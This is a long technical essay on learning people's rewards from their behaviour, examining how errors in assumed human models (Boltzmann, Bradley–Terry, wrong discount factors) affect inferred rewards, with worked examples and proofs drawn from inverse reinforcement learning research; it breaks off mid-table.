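Steinhardt and Evans give a case that this remedy doesn't solve. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or is sure he would relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts what he would do across a wide range of hypothetical situations, but we wouldn't want an AI assistant to keep offering him cigarettes. Our knowledge of addiction and people makes us think Bob may not value smoking, and we can't get that knowledge from a record of what he does. Someone else might insist that he does value it, and we couldn't settle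 the disagreement by looking at his behaviour.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He thinks the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what that person wants "remains wide open" even then. Machine learning normally improves a model by correcting its wrong predictions, but here the predictions are already perfect, and the table doesn't show which actions were mistakes. We could ask what the human brain is optimising, but Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what we want to find. He thinks simple models of error can be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

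*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about people who learn from experience. A user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed chance of success, and comes to favour those that seem to work. If an option succeeds half the time but she mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, it seems to her to succeed 70% of the time. She behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed as often as hers seem to. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know how often the options succeed can do no better than guess which user is choosing, even after watching indefinitely.

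Economists have the same difficulty. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (2024) examines models such as those in which people first narrow down their options and then choose from what is left. In many such models, perfectly consistent choices reveal no preferences, since the first stage alone could have determined them. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) describes three models of imperfect choice that stay ambiguous even when the economist sees what someone picks from every possible menu.

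### Prediction error and model error

These results matter for the question about $K$, because the model error in a guarantee isn't the same as prediction error, which is

$$\text{prediction error} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\tilde\theta)\right)\right].$$

The weighted divergence that Hong and colleagues use differs only in having the true reward $\theta^*$ in place of the inferred reward $\tilde\theta$. We can estimate prediction error from behaviour, but not model error.

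Suppose the habit explanation of the driver is true, but we assume a Boltzmann model. If we infer a large bonus for the river road at all hours, the prediction error is almost zero but the model error is large, as it was for the driver who knew only the river road. Now suppose instead that she loves the river road at all hours, and the large bonus is her true reward. Then both errors are almost zero. The data and the human model are the same in both cases, so we cannot determine the model error from them.

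Making a human model predict behaviour better therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the error that a guarantee depends on. We can measure that error only on tasks where we know what the person wants, or are willing to assume it.

### Assumptions that can separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these, but they don't think value learning is hopeless, and they hope that a few simple assumptions will be enough to learn the rest from data.

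In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) consider which explanations some modest assumptions would rule out, then test the assumptions on simulated people, with mixed results. One assumption is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Together with a preference for simple planners, this rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next. It doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, under which a person acts against her own goals, so Shah and colleagues also consider assuming that she is close to optimal, which does. But if we assume she is too close to optimal, we favour the greedy explanation, under which the driver makes no mistakes and we can't help her.

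We could also use people's judgements about each other. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people had little trouble allowing for one another's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A system that learned these assumptions could probably interpret the driver's habit correctly, and perhaps Bob's smoking. The assumptions would help less where people's judgements differ. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

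Economics has a version of this idea, which is to respect people's choices "as judged by themselves". *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes the aim as finding the preferences that people would endorse under better conditions, free of errors and lapses of self-control. This keeps the observer's tastes out of the answer, but someone still has to decide which conditions are better.

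Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might help too. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called when she expected to win or to lose. But we would first need to know what the program's variables represented, and nobody has worked that out for the human brain.

Experiments can distinguish some biases from an accurate view of the world. Biechy and colleagues consider users with confirmation bias, who discount failures of an option they already believe in. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who is confident enough keeps choosing it. After enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart from a single further choice, with as little error as we like. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on the user's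 beliefs. It also assumes that the user only wants successes, but someone who keeps going back to a restaurant after bad meals may be biased, or may like the company there.

The remaining approach is to study people on tasks where we already know the goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of a serving player who gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. If we fix the reward and place some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, we can infer the player's beliefs from their choices. We can also measure the human model's error directly by comparing its predictions under the known reward with what the player does.

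Schwarzer and colleagues use known goals without building a human model. They train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards. They prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, its predictions become as good as the evidence allows, however irrational the behaviour is. But the people whose rewards it later predicts must behave in the same way as those in the training examples. Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what we learn from how someone plays a game may not apply to how she plans her retirement. We also can't check the result against known goals there, because we don't already know what she wants from her retirement.

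## A proof that reward error shrinks as the human model improves

If human choices reveal rewards sharply enough, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; d_{\text{weighted}}.$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters, and the right side uses the weighted KL divergence. The constant $K$ is therefore $2/c$, so the guarantee weakens as $c$ gets smaller.

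### How sharply choices reveal tastes

The number $c$ comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Plot the log-probability that the human model gives to any action against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downward everywhere, in every direction, at a rate of at least $c$:

$$-\nabla^2_\theta \log \tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta) \;\succeq\; c\,I \qquad \text{for every } s,\ a \text{ and } \theta.$$

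Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with chocolate and vanilla. Let $\theta$ be how much more someone likes chocolate than vanilla. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks chocolate with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The log of this probability rises steeply when $\theta$ is negative and flattens as $\theta$ grows, and the curve for vanilla is its mirror image. Both curves are concave, with second derivative $-\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))$, which is −0.25 when she likes the flavours equally and −0.018 when $\theta = 4$.

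Suppose that people who like chocolate more pick it more often up to a point, but those who love it save it for special occasions. The probability of picking vanilla then falls and rises again as $\theta$ increases, so its curve bends upward at the bottom of the dip. An observer who sees someone take vanilla could conclude either that she dislikes chocolate or that she loves it, and a slight change in the human model could switch the estimate from one to the other. Strong log-concavity rules this out because it makes every log-probability curve bend downward, and a sum of such curves has a single peak.

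The condition can only hold over a limited range of rewards. If it held for every $\theta$, each action's probability would fall towards zero as $\theta$ grew, which is impossible because the probabilities of finitely many actions must add up to 1. A researcher therefore has to bound the rewards, and the flattest point within those bounds sets $c$.

The value of $c$ also depends on how we write the reward down. If we give each flavour its own parameter, we can add 1 to both without changing any choice, so the curve is flat in that direction and $c$ is zero. Skalse and Abate criticise the theorem for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and for relying on strong log-concavity, which they call "rather opaque". These complaints are closely related, because strong log-concavity guarantees a unique best fit and a flat direction rules out any positive $c$.

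Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which the condition fails. Failures like this can arise whenever one action leads to further choices. Suppose a driver can go straight home or take a turn-off that leads to both a crowded market and a quiet wood. Let $\theta$ be how much she likes crowds, so that the market is worth $\theta$, the wood $-\theta$ and going home 0. The turn-off is worth as much as the destination she prefers, which is $|\theta|$. With a temperature of 1, the Boltzmann model gives her a 95% chance of turning off if $\theta$ is 3 or −3, but a 50% chance if it is 0, so the probability again dips between two higher values.

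In this case the observer will probably still get the right answer, because the driver's next move shows which destination she wanted. When log-concavity fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, but the inference may work anyway.

### Deriving the bound

The proof is short if we suppose that the observer has unlimited data. Maximum likelihood then chooses the reward $\tilde\theta$ that minimises the average loss

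$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w^*,\; a \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)}\left[-\log \tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)\right].$$

1. Every $\log\tilde\pi$ bends downward at a rate of at least $c$, so $L$, an average of their negatives, bends upward at a rate of at least $c$. Since $L$ has its minimum at $\tilde\theta$, it must rise from there at least as fast as a parabola:

$$L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) \;\ge\; \frac{c}{2}\,\|\theta^* - \tilde\theta\|_2^2.$$

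2. Adding $\log \pi^*(a \mid s;\theta^*)$ inside both averages leaves their difference unchanged and turns each one into a KL divergence:

$$L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\theta^*)\right)\right]}_{\text{model error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^*(\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\tilde\theta)\right)\right]}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

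3. The prediction error is never negative, so we can drop it. Combining the two steps gives

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\left(\text{model error} - \text{prediction error}\right) \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; d_{\text{weighted}}.$$

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses the same technique as step 2, expressing the gap between a fitted policy's likelihood and the best achievable likelihood as a difference of two KL divergences.

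The derivation requires the assumed human model to be log-concave, but it assumes nothing about how the person really turns rewards into behaviour. The researcher chooses the assumed model and so can check this condition. Any example in which a tiny model error ruins the inferred reward, as in the paper's negative theorem, must therefore use a human model without a usable $c$.

The middle expression in step 3 also shows that, for a given model error, the bound is loosest when the prediction error is zero, as it nearly was for the driver who knew only the river road.

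Step 1 assumes more than the proof requires. The *average* loss must bend upward, but the curves for some single actions need not. The two versions of the Boltzmann model differ here. If we apply the exponential formula to whole routes, the driver ends up at the market with log-probability $\theta - \log(1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta})$, which bends downward everywhere, although the curve for the turn-off alone still has a dip. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version for people whose planning takes their own randomness into account. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average loss never bends downward, and it is strictly curved in every direction that behaviour can reveal.

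With a finite dataset, the likelihood can lose this property if actions have random outcomes. A program might then fail to find the best fit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the problem with a different loss, which agrees with the likelihood when data are unlimited and keeps this property even with a finite dataset.

Hong and colleagues take a different route to the same constant in the appendix to their paper, and one step of it doesn't hold in general. The argument subtracts the average of

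$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s;\tilde\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\tilde\theta)}$$

and treats it as a KL divergence, which could not be negative. But the average is over the actions of a person with the true reward $\theta^*$, and a KL divergence would need the actions of a person with the inferred reward $\tilde\theta$. The term they subtract can therefore be negative. Suppose the person picks one of two options 90% of the time, and the fitted model predicts exactly that, but a person who really had the inferred reward would pick each option half the time. The average is then $0.9\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.1\log(0.5/0.1) = -0.37$. The same appendix contains another inequality, which uses log-concavity of the assumed model alone and gives the factor $2/c$ when data are unlimited. So the theorem is sound in that limit.

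The theorem can't hold for a small dataset unless it allows for sampling error. If the human model is perfect, the right side of the theorem is zero, which implies no reward error, but ten choices are too few to reveal a person's exact preferences.

### One choice in twenty at random

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two options, and the better one is worth 3 more to her. She follows the Bradley–Terry model, except that 5% of the time she isn't paying attention and picks at random. She then takes the better option with probability $0.95 \times \sigma(3) + 0.025 = 0.930$, rather than the 0.953 that Bradley–Terry predicts. An observer who assumes she always follows Bradley–Terry will infer a difference of $\log(0.930/0.070) = 2.59$, which is too low by 0.41.

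To apply the theorem, suppose we know the difference lies between 0 and 4. The curve is flattest at 4, so $c = 0.0177$. The KL divergence between 0.930 and 0.953 is 0.0050, so the bound on the error is $\sqrt{(2/0.0177) \times 0.0050} = 0.75$. The true error is a little over half of that. The table also includes a person who picks at random half as often, and another with a stronger preference, for whom we allow differences of up to 7.

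| True difference | Random picks | Inferred difference | Error | KL divergence | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2.59 | 0.41 | 0.0050 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.77 | 0.23 | 0.0013 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 5% | 3.57 | 2.43 | 0.041 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 4.19 | 1.81 | 0.014 | 5.6 |

In the bound that Hong and colleagues call linear, the *squared* error in the reward is linear in the KL divergence, so the KL divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself. But for small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the real and predicted probabilities. When random picks fall from 5% to 2.5%, that gap halves, the KL divergence falls by a factor of 3.8, and both the bound and the true error fall by nearly half. So when the model is already accurate, the error in the reward shrinks about as fast as the error in the predicted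 probabilities.

The bound stops being useful when the preference is strong. A bound of 9.5 adds nothing if we already know that the difference is between 0 and 7. The actual error is large too, since the observer infers 3.57 instead of 6. Someone who picks at random 5% of the time will take the worse option at least 2.5% of the time, however much she dislikes it. Under Bradley–Terry, that rate implies a difference of 3.66, so the observer can never infer more than that. To bring the error down to 0.41 for a true difference of 6, she would have to pick at random only about one time in 400.

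This happens because Bradley–Terry gives almost no probability to a choice against a strong preference. The curvature at a reward difference of $x$ is roughly $e^{-x}$, so $2/c$ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, from 113 for a range of 4 to about 2,200 for a range of 7.

This is a practical problem in training language models, where people often agree that one answer is far better than another. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier guarantees on how many comparisons are needed for the type of training it studies all contain the same exponential, so they soon become vacuous. It proposes an algorithm that chooses more carefully which answers to compare, and the algorithm's guarantee avoids the exponential. But this only reduces the number of comparisons needed when people do follow Bradley–Terry. It doesn't correct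 the error in the example above, where the observer infers 3.57 even with unlimited data.

### Mistaken beliefs and myopia

Hong and colleagues add corollaries for two kinds of systematic bias, myopia and wrong beliefs about how the world works. Each corollary bounds the KL divergence in terms of the size of the bias, and Theorem 3 then multiplies that bound by $2/c$.

We can get explicit constants by bounding how much the bias changes the values the person attaches to actions. If it changes each value $Q(s,a)$ by at most $D$, the KL divergence between the biased and unbiased Boltzmann policies is at most $D^2/2\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. By Theorem 3, the error in the reward is then at most $D/(\tau\sqrt{c})$.

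Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and that people otherwise plan optimally. Someone who plans with discount factor $\gamma^*$ when the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$ has

$$D \le \frac{R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}.$$

For wrong beliefs, let $\delta$ be the most probability that the person wrongly shifts from some outcomes of an action to others. Then

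$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The driver thinks her chance of getting over the snowy pass is 93%, when it is actually 70%. She values getting over at 10 and getting stuck at −20, so setting out seems worth 7.8 to her instead of 1. If staying at home is worth 0 and the temperature is 5, she sets out 83% of the time, but an observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate predicts 55%. The KL divergence between her choices and this prediction is 0.17, within the bound of 0.93 given by $D = 6.8$.

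The reward error is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants grow quickly for people who look far ahead, because small errors build up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor or in the probabilities can shift a value by about 0.9 times the largest reward. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person uses 0.98, the possible shift is 50 times the largest reward.

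Both corollaries also concern people who plan several steps ahead, the case where log-concavity is most likely to fail. The bounds on the KL divergence hold even if it fails, but we need a positive $c$ to turn them into bounds on the reward.

Other people, such as someone finding out which kinds of film they enjoy, start out mistaken and learn from experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models such a person as acting Boltzmann-rationally on their current estimate of the rewards, and assumes the average error in this estimate shrinks towards zero. The human model is wrong at the start and gradually becomes right. An observer can infer the rewards from how often the person has chosen each action so far, and the paper proves a guarantee on the resulting error.

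The guarantee depends on the Boltzmann assumption. Suppose we assume only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward they miss by not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. Then for any inference method, there is some no-regret person for whom the error in the inferred reward never shrinks to zero. The observer can still learn which action is best, by guessing that it is the person's most recent choice, but can't learn how much worse the other actions are. The guarantee therefore requires both that people get better at pursuing what they want and that their remaining mistakes follow a pattern the observer knows.

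### What more data can and can't fix

Theorem 3 leaves out the error that comes from having limited data. We can put it back by splitting the total error in two. If $\hat\theta_n$ is the estimate from $n$ observations and $\tilde\theta$ is the one from unlimited data, then

$$\|\hat\theta_n - \theta^*\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|\hat\theta_n - \tilde\theta\|}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

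Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the sampling part of the error for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that the square of this part shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so four times as much data halves it, even if the human model is wrong. They also prove that no method can do much better when the human model is right and each action has only one possible outcome. But the estimate converges to the best-fitting reward, which may not be the person's own if the human model is wrong. The derivation of Theorem 3 bounds the distance between these two rewards, which doesn't depend on $n$.

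For the person who picks at random 5% of the time and has a true difference of 3, the typical sampling error is about 0.39 after 100 choices and 0.04 after 10,000. The misspecification error is 0.41 in both cases. Collecting more data is therefore as valuable as improving the human model after 100 choices, but after 10,000 nearly all the remaining error comes from the human model.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, make a similar split for a system that learns from comparisons but can't see everything that matters. A chatbot, for example, sees a user's words and clicks but has to guess at the user's goals and beliefs, using a model of how these change during a conversation. The bound on the reward error has three parts:

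$$\underbrace{\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{O\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\zeta}}\right)}_{\text{wrong guesses}} + \underbrace{O\left(\sqrt{\zeta}\right)}_{\text{regularisation}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of reward parameters and $\epsilon$ the average error in the guesses. The number $\zeta$ sets the strength of a correction that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons say little about some parameters. The constant $\rho$ is the curvature of the logistic formula at the largest reward difference allowed, so it plays the part of $c$ and shrinks exponentially in the same way. (It affects the term for wrong guesses too, though this summary of the bound leaves it out.)

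Collecting more comparisons reduces only the sampling term. With the best choice of $\zeta$, the other two terms are of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so they halve when the error in the guesses falls to a quarter, as with the KL divergence in Theorem 3. Once $N$ reaches the order of $1/\epsilon$, further comparisons help little. Past errors in the system's guesses about hidden states also have to fade instead of compounding, and Zolnouri and Cayci need a fairly strong assumption to ensure this. They also assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so random picks would add an error that none of the three terms covers.

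*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the error according to the steps of its algorithm. The algorithm estimates the person's policy, then works out the long-run value of each action, and computes the reward from the result. The researcher fixes the average reward in each state in advance to select one of the many equivalent rewards. The bound on the reward error is the error in the values plus a multiple of the error in the estimated log-probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.9, that multiple is at least 10.

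When the policy comes from limited data, this part of the bound also grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, the term becomes ten times larger. This is the curvature problem again, since someone who almost never takes an action gives us little evidence of how bad she thinks it is.

Both terms in this bound can fall to zero while the inferred reward is still wrong, because neither measures model error. The paper acknowledges that if people don't follow the assumed model, the algorithm may not find their actual reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does include a separate term for misspecification, which it measures as the distance between the person's reward and the reward that explains their behaviour.

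### A better model can be harder to learn from

In a December 2023 talk, Dragan described the condition as requiring people's actions to be log-concave in the reward parameters. Dragan said this "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost", and concluded that better human models are likely to lead to better reward models.

With unlimited data, only the assumed model has to satisfy the condition, not people themselves. This helps if we want a guarantee for a simple model such as Bradley–Terry. But a more accurate model may have a smaller $c$ or none at all, which is a problem for the idea that we should keep improving the model.

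For example, the random picks can be built into the human model by giving the better option probability $0.025 + 0.95\,\sigma(\theta)$. The model is then exactly right, and with unlimited data it recovers the true difference of 3, but it isn't log-concave. Under this model, people sometimes choose the worse option through inattention, however strong their preference, so strengthening an already strong preference hardly makes that choice less likely. Once the difference exceeds about 1.8, the log-probability of choosing the worse option becomes convex. Theorem 3 requires log-concavity, so it gives no guarantee for this correct model, even though it guarantees an error of at most 0.75 for the wrong model that leaves out the random picks.

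The theorem shows that a smaller KL divergence gives a better bound as long as $c$ stays the same. It can't be used to compare two human models with different curvature, and the curvature changes when researchers replace one model with a more realistic one. Dragan's conclusion is plausible, and correct in this example, but it is stronger than what the theorem proves.

It may be possible to close the gap, because the proof requires only that the average loss rise like a parabola from its minimum. For the corrected model and a true difference of 3, it does so across the range from 0 to 4, with a constant of about 0.016, almost as good as the Bradley–Terry model's 0.0177. A researcher could run the same check on any proposed human model by simulating people with known rewards. Skalse and Abate note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical cases, and this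 weaker condition would be better to test.

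## Proofs that a nearly correct human model can give a very wrong reward

The linear bound covers only human models with enough curvature. Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result, Theorem 2, which covers every human model in settings where actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ from the model, in every state and for every reward, but whose true reward is far from the one we would infer from those actions.

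"Far" means at least half the range of possible rewards. (The paper states something stronger, a squared error above half the squared range. But if the inferred reward is in the middle of a one-dimensional range, no reward is more than half the range away, so the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the squared range.)

### A person built around the data

The proof fixes the data first and then constructs the person. The inferred reward $\tilde\theta$ depends only on the observed actions and the assumed human model, so nothing we suppose about the person can change it. We choose a true reward $\theta^*$ as far from $\tilde\theta$ as possible and construct a person who follows the human model exactly for every reward except $\theta^*$. If her reward is $\theta^*$, she is more likely than the model predicts to choose actions in tiny intervals around the ones we observed. We can make these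 intervals so narrow that her actions rarely fall in them, which keeps the KL divergence small. With $n$ observed actions, a width proportional to $\epsilon/n$ is narrow enough.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single action. Someone picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and gets the reward

$$r(a;\theta) = a^{\theta}(1-a)^{1-\theta}.$$

If $\theta$ is near 1, she prefers high numbers, and if it is near 0, she prefers low ones. Suppose we see her pick 0.99. (The paper uses 1, but the reward there is zero for every $\theta$, so the example needs a number slightly below 1.) A Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1 infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. In fact her $\theta$ is below 0.001, and people like her choose numbers in a tiny interval around 0.99 with a probability density about a billion times what the model predicts.

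If the interval is $10^{-13}$ wide, she lands in it about once in 17,000 choices, and the KL divergence is 0.0012. The observer's estimate is then at the wrong end of the range. The model error is about the same for the person with a true difference of 3 who picks at random 2.5% of the time, but for that person the observer infers 2.77.

Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the bias at exactly the actions in the dataset. They try to rule out bad luck by requiring every observed action to be the person's most likely one. The number 0.99 meets this requirement, since her probability density peaks there. But the peak is so narrow that she almost never picks 0.99, and she has no special preference for 0.98. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a dataset may not represent what the person usually does.

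The evidence in the example is also very weak. A choice of 0.99 is only 2.7 times as likely for someone with $\theta$ near 1 as for someone with $\theta$ near 0. A hundred more choices by the same woman would typically favour values near 0 by a factor of millions. To make the estimate badly wrong again, we would have to replace her with someone who had 101 such biases. The linear bound rules out this kind of failure for any human model with a positive $c$ when data is unlimited, but the failure is always possible with a fixed dataset, because we can construct such a person after seeing the data. The construction does require continuous actions, since a choice between two roads has no narrow interval in which to place a bias.

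Statisticians had already found a similar problem in Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in. Hong and colleagues cite *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), in which Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions. Björn Sprungk showed in 2020 that small changes to a model lead to only small changes in the conclusions if the distance between models is measured differently.

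### A definition of robustness

A second group of negative results holds no matter how much data the program has. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) assumes that the program already knows the person's whole policy, so only the human model can be wrong. The assumed human model, $f$, and the person's real behaviour, $g$, are both functions that take a reward and return a policy. If the true reward is $R^*$, the program is given the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$.

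A year later, Skalse and Abate defined $f$ as *$\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$* if it meets four conditions:

1. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart. So whatever the program infers is close to the truth.
2. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart. So the program would also do well if the human model were right. Otherwise a model could pass by luck, because real people happened never to behave in the ways it misreads.
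3. For every policy that $g$ produces, some reward makes $f$ produce it too. So the program never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

The driver who knows only the river road violates condition 3, because she takes that road every day and a Boltzmann model never gives an action a probability of exactly 1. Skalse and Abate think we could drop the condition for most reasonable algorithms, which would treat the actions she never takes as improbable rather than impossible. But for this driver, treating them that way makes the estimated value of the view grow without limit, so the condition matters in practice.

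In the 2023 paper, two rewards are either equivalent or not. They are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, if they rank all policies the same way. The 2024 paper instead uses the STARC distance, which runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking.

### Mistakes that look like tastes

Under the STARC distance, we can say exactly which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates. Skalse and Abate prove that it is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with some different $g$ if and only if there is a function $t$, from rewards to rewards, such that

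$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{and}\quad d(R, t(R)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } R.$$

So the person must behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person with slightly different tastes would. If she does, the program infers $t(R)$, or something that ranks policies like $t(R)$, which is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Conversely, if what the program infers is always within $\epsilon$ of the truth, we can define $t(R)$ as whatever it infers.

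This is close to restating the definition, and Skalse and Abate admit that the condition is hard to interpret. It does give us a way to check a particular bias, which is to work out what tastes the program would mistake it for. The mistaken reward can differ from the true one by any amount of potential shaping, redistribution and rescaling. To stay within a distance of 0.1, any further change can be up to about 20% of the length of the standardised reward. (The 2024 conference paper gives a formula that works out at half this. Skalse and Abate correct it in a longer paper.)

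Suppose someone chooses between three options worth 6, 3 and 0 to her. She follows the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, except that she picks at random 5% of the time. She behaves exactly as if she followed the model all the time and the options were worth 3.9, 1.2 and 0, which is a STARC distance of 0.11 from her true reward. If the options are instead worth 1,000, 990 and 0, she takes the best one 97% of the time and each of the others about 1.7% of the time, so the program infers that the other two are equally bad. The distance is then 0.50. So if preferences can be arbitrarily strong, picking at random 5% of the time is enough to prevent any useful guarantee under this definition.

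A wrong temperature does no harm by this standard, because it only rescales the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error in the Boltzmann model that leaves the whole ranking exactly right. The temperature can even depend on the person's reward, so people who care more may choose more carefully, but it must be the same in every state. If a driver is more erratic after dark, the learned reward will understate how much she cares about her route at night.

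The Boltzmann model can be much less accurate if we only want the right optimal policies. The person only has to give every action some chance and, in every state, take the best actions most often. The woman who sometimes picks at random meets this condition, and the program identifies her favourite option in both cases. But in a summary for a wider audience, Skalse and Abate point out that this standard may not be enough when the program can't compute an optimal policy, which is usually the case in complex environments. The program then also has to rank the options below the best one correctly, with 990 above 0.

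The model of a perfectly rational person does worst, since it tolerates no misspecification even on the weaker standard.

### People who hardly care

We might hope for a guarantee that covers every small error in the human model, whatever its form. Skalse and Abate show what this would take. Suppose the person's policy is always within some distance $\delta$ of the policy that the model predicts for her true reward. The inferred reward is then sure to be within $\epsilon$ of the truth if and only if rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. (They consider only errors that produce policies the model could also produce.)

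To see why this is necessary, suppose the model predicts almost the same policy for two very different rewards. A person could behave under each reward as the model predicts for the other. The model's predictions would then never be off by more than $\delta$, but the program would always pick the wrong reward of the two.

Skalse and Abate then prove that no *continuous* human model meets this requirement under the STARC distance, for any $\epsilon$ below 1 and any $\delta$ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as they do in the Boltzmann model.

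The counterexamples involve people who are almost indifferent between their options. Let $R$ be a reward of −20 for the fast road and −25 for the river road. With a temperature of 1, a driver with the reward $0.001R$ takes the fast road 50.12% of the time, and a driver with the opposite reward, $-0.001R$, takes it 49.88% of the time. If the human model is off by a quarter of a percentage point, the program can infer the exact opposite of a driver's preferences.

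Skalse and Abate call this example "not too concerning by itself", since few people have rewards so close to zero and a program is unlikely to infer one. But they argue that requiring rewards to have some minimum size isn't enough to solve the problem. If we add the same large potential shaping to the rewards of the two drivers above, we can make both rewards as big as we like, yet they still rank policies in opposite orders and the drivers still behave almost identically.

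I don't find this reply very convincing, because shaping doesn't affect how a reward ranks policies. The drivers in the new example are just as indifferent as before, so we can instead require a minimum size for what remains after removing shaping and redistribution, which is the $c(R)$ in the definition of the STARC distance. If we also set a maximum, the Boltzmann model passes the test. For every $\epsilon$ there is some $\delta > 0$ such that rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. This holds because the possible values of $c(R)$ form a closed and bounded set, different values always give different policies, and the policy varies continuously with $c(R)$. The $\delta$ may be tiny if we allow strong preferences, for the same reason that $c$ in the linear bound is tiny.

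In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate agree that assumptions about the true reward could rule out this counterexample. They add that such assumptions could not rule out any of their other negative results.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Misspecified discount factors are a more serious problem. Recall the driver who can go straight home or stop at a viewpoint. Let $R_1$ give her 1 point for reaching the viewpoint and nothing for anything else. To get $R_2$, add potential shaping of size 1,000 at the viewpoint for a discount factor of 0.94. This adds 940 points for driving there and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. Her total for stopping is then:

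| Reward | Discount factor 0.94 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | $1$ | $1$ |
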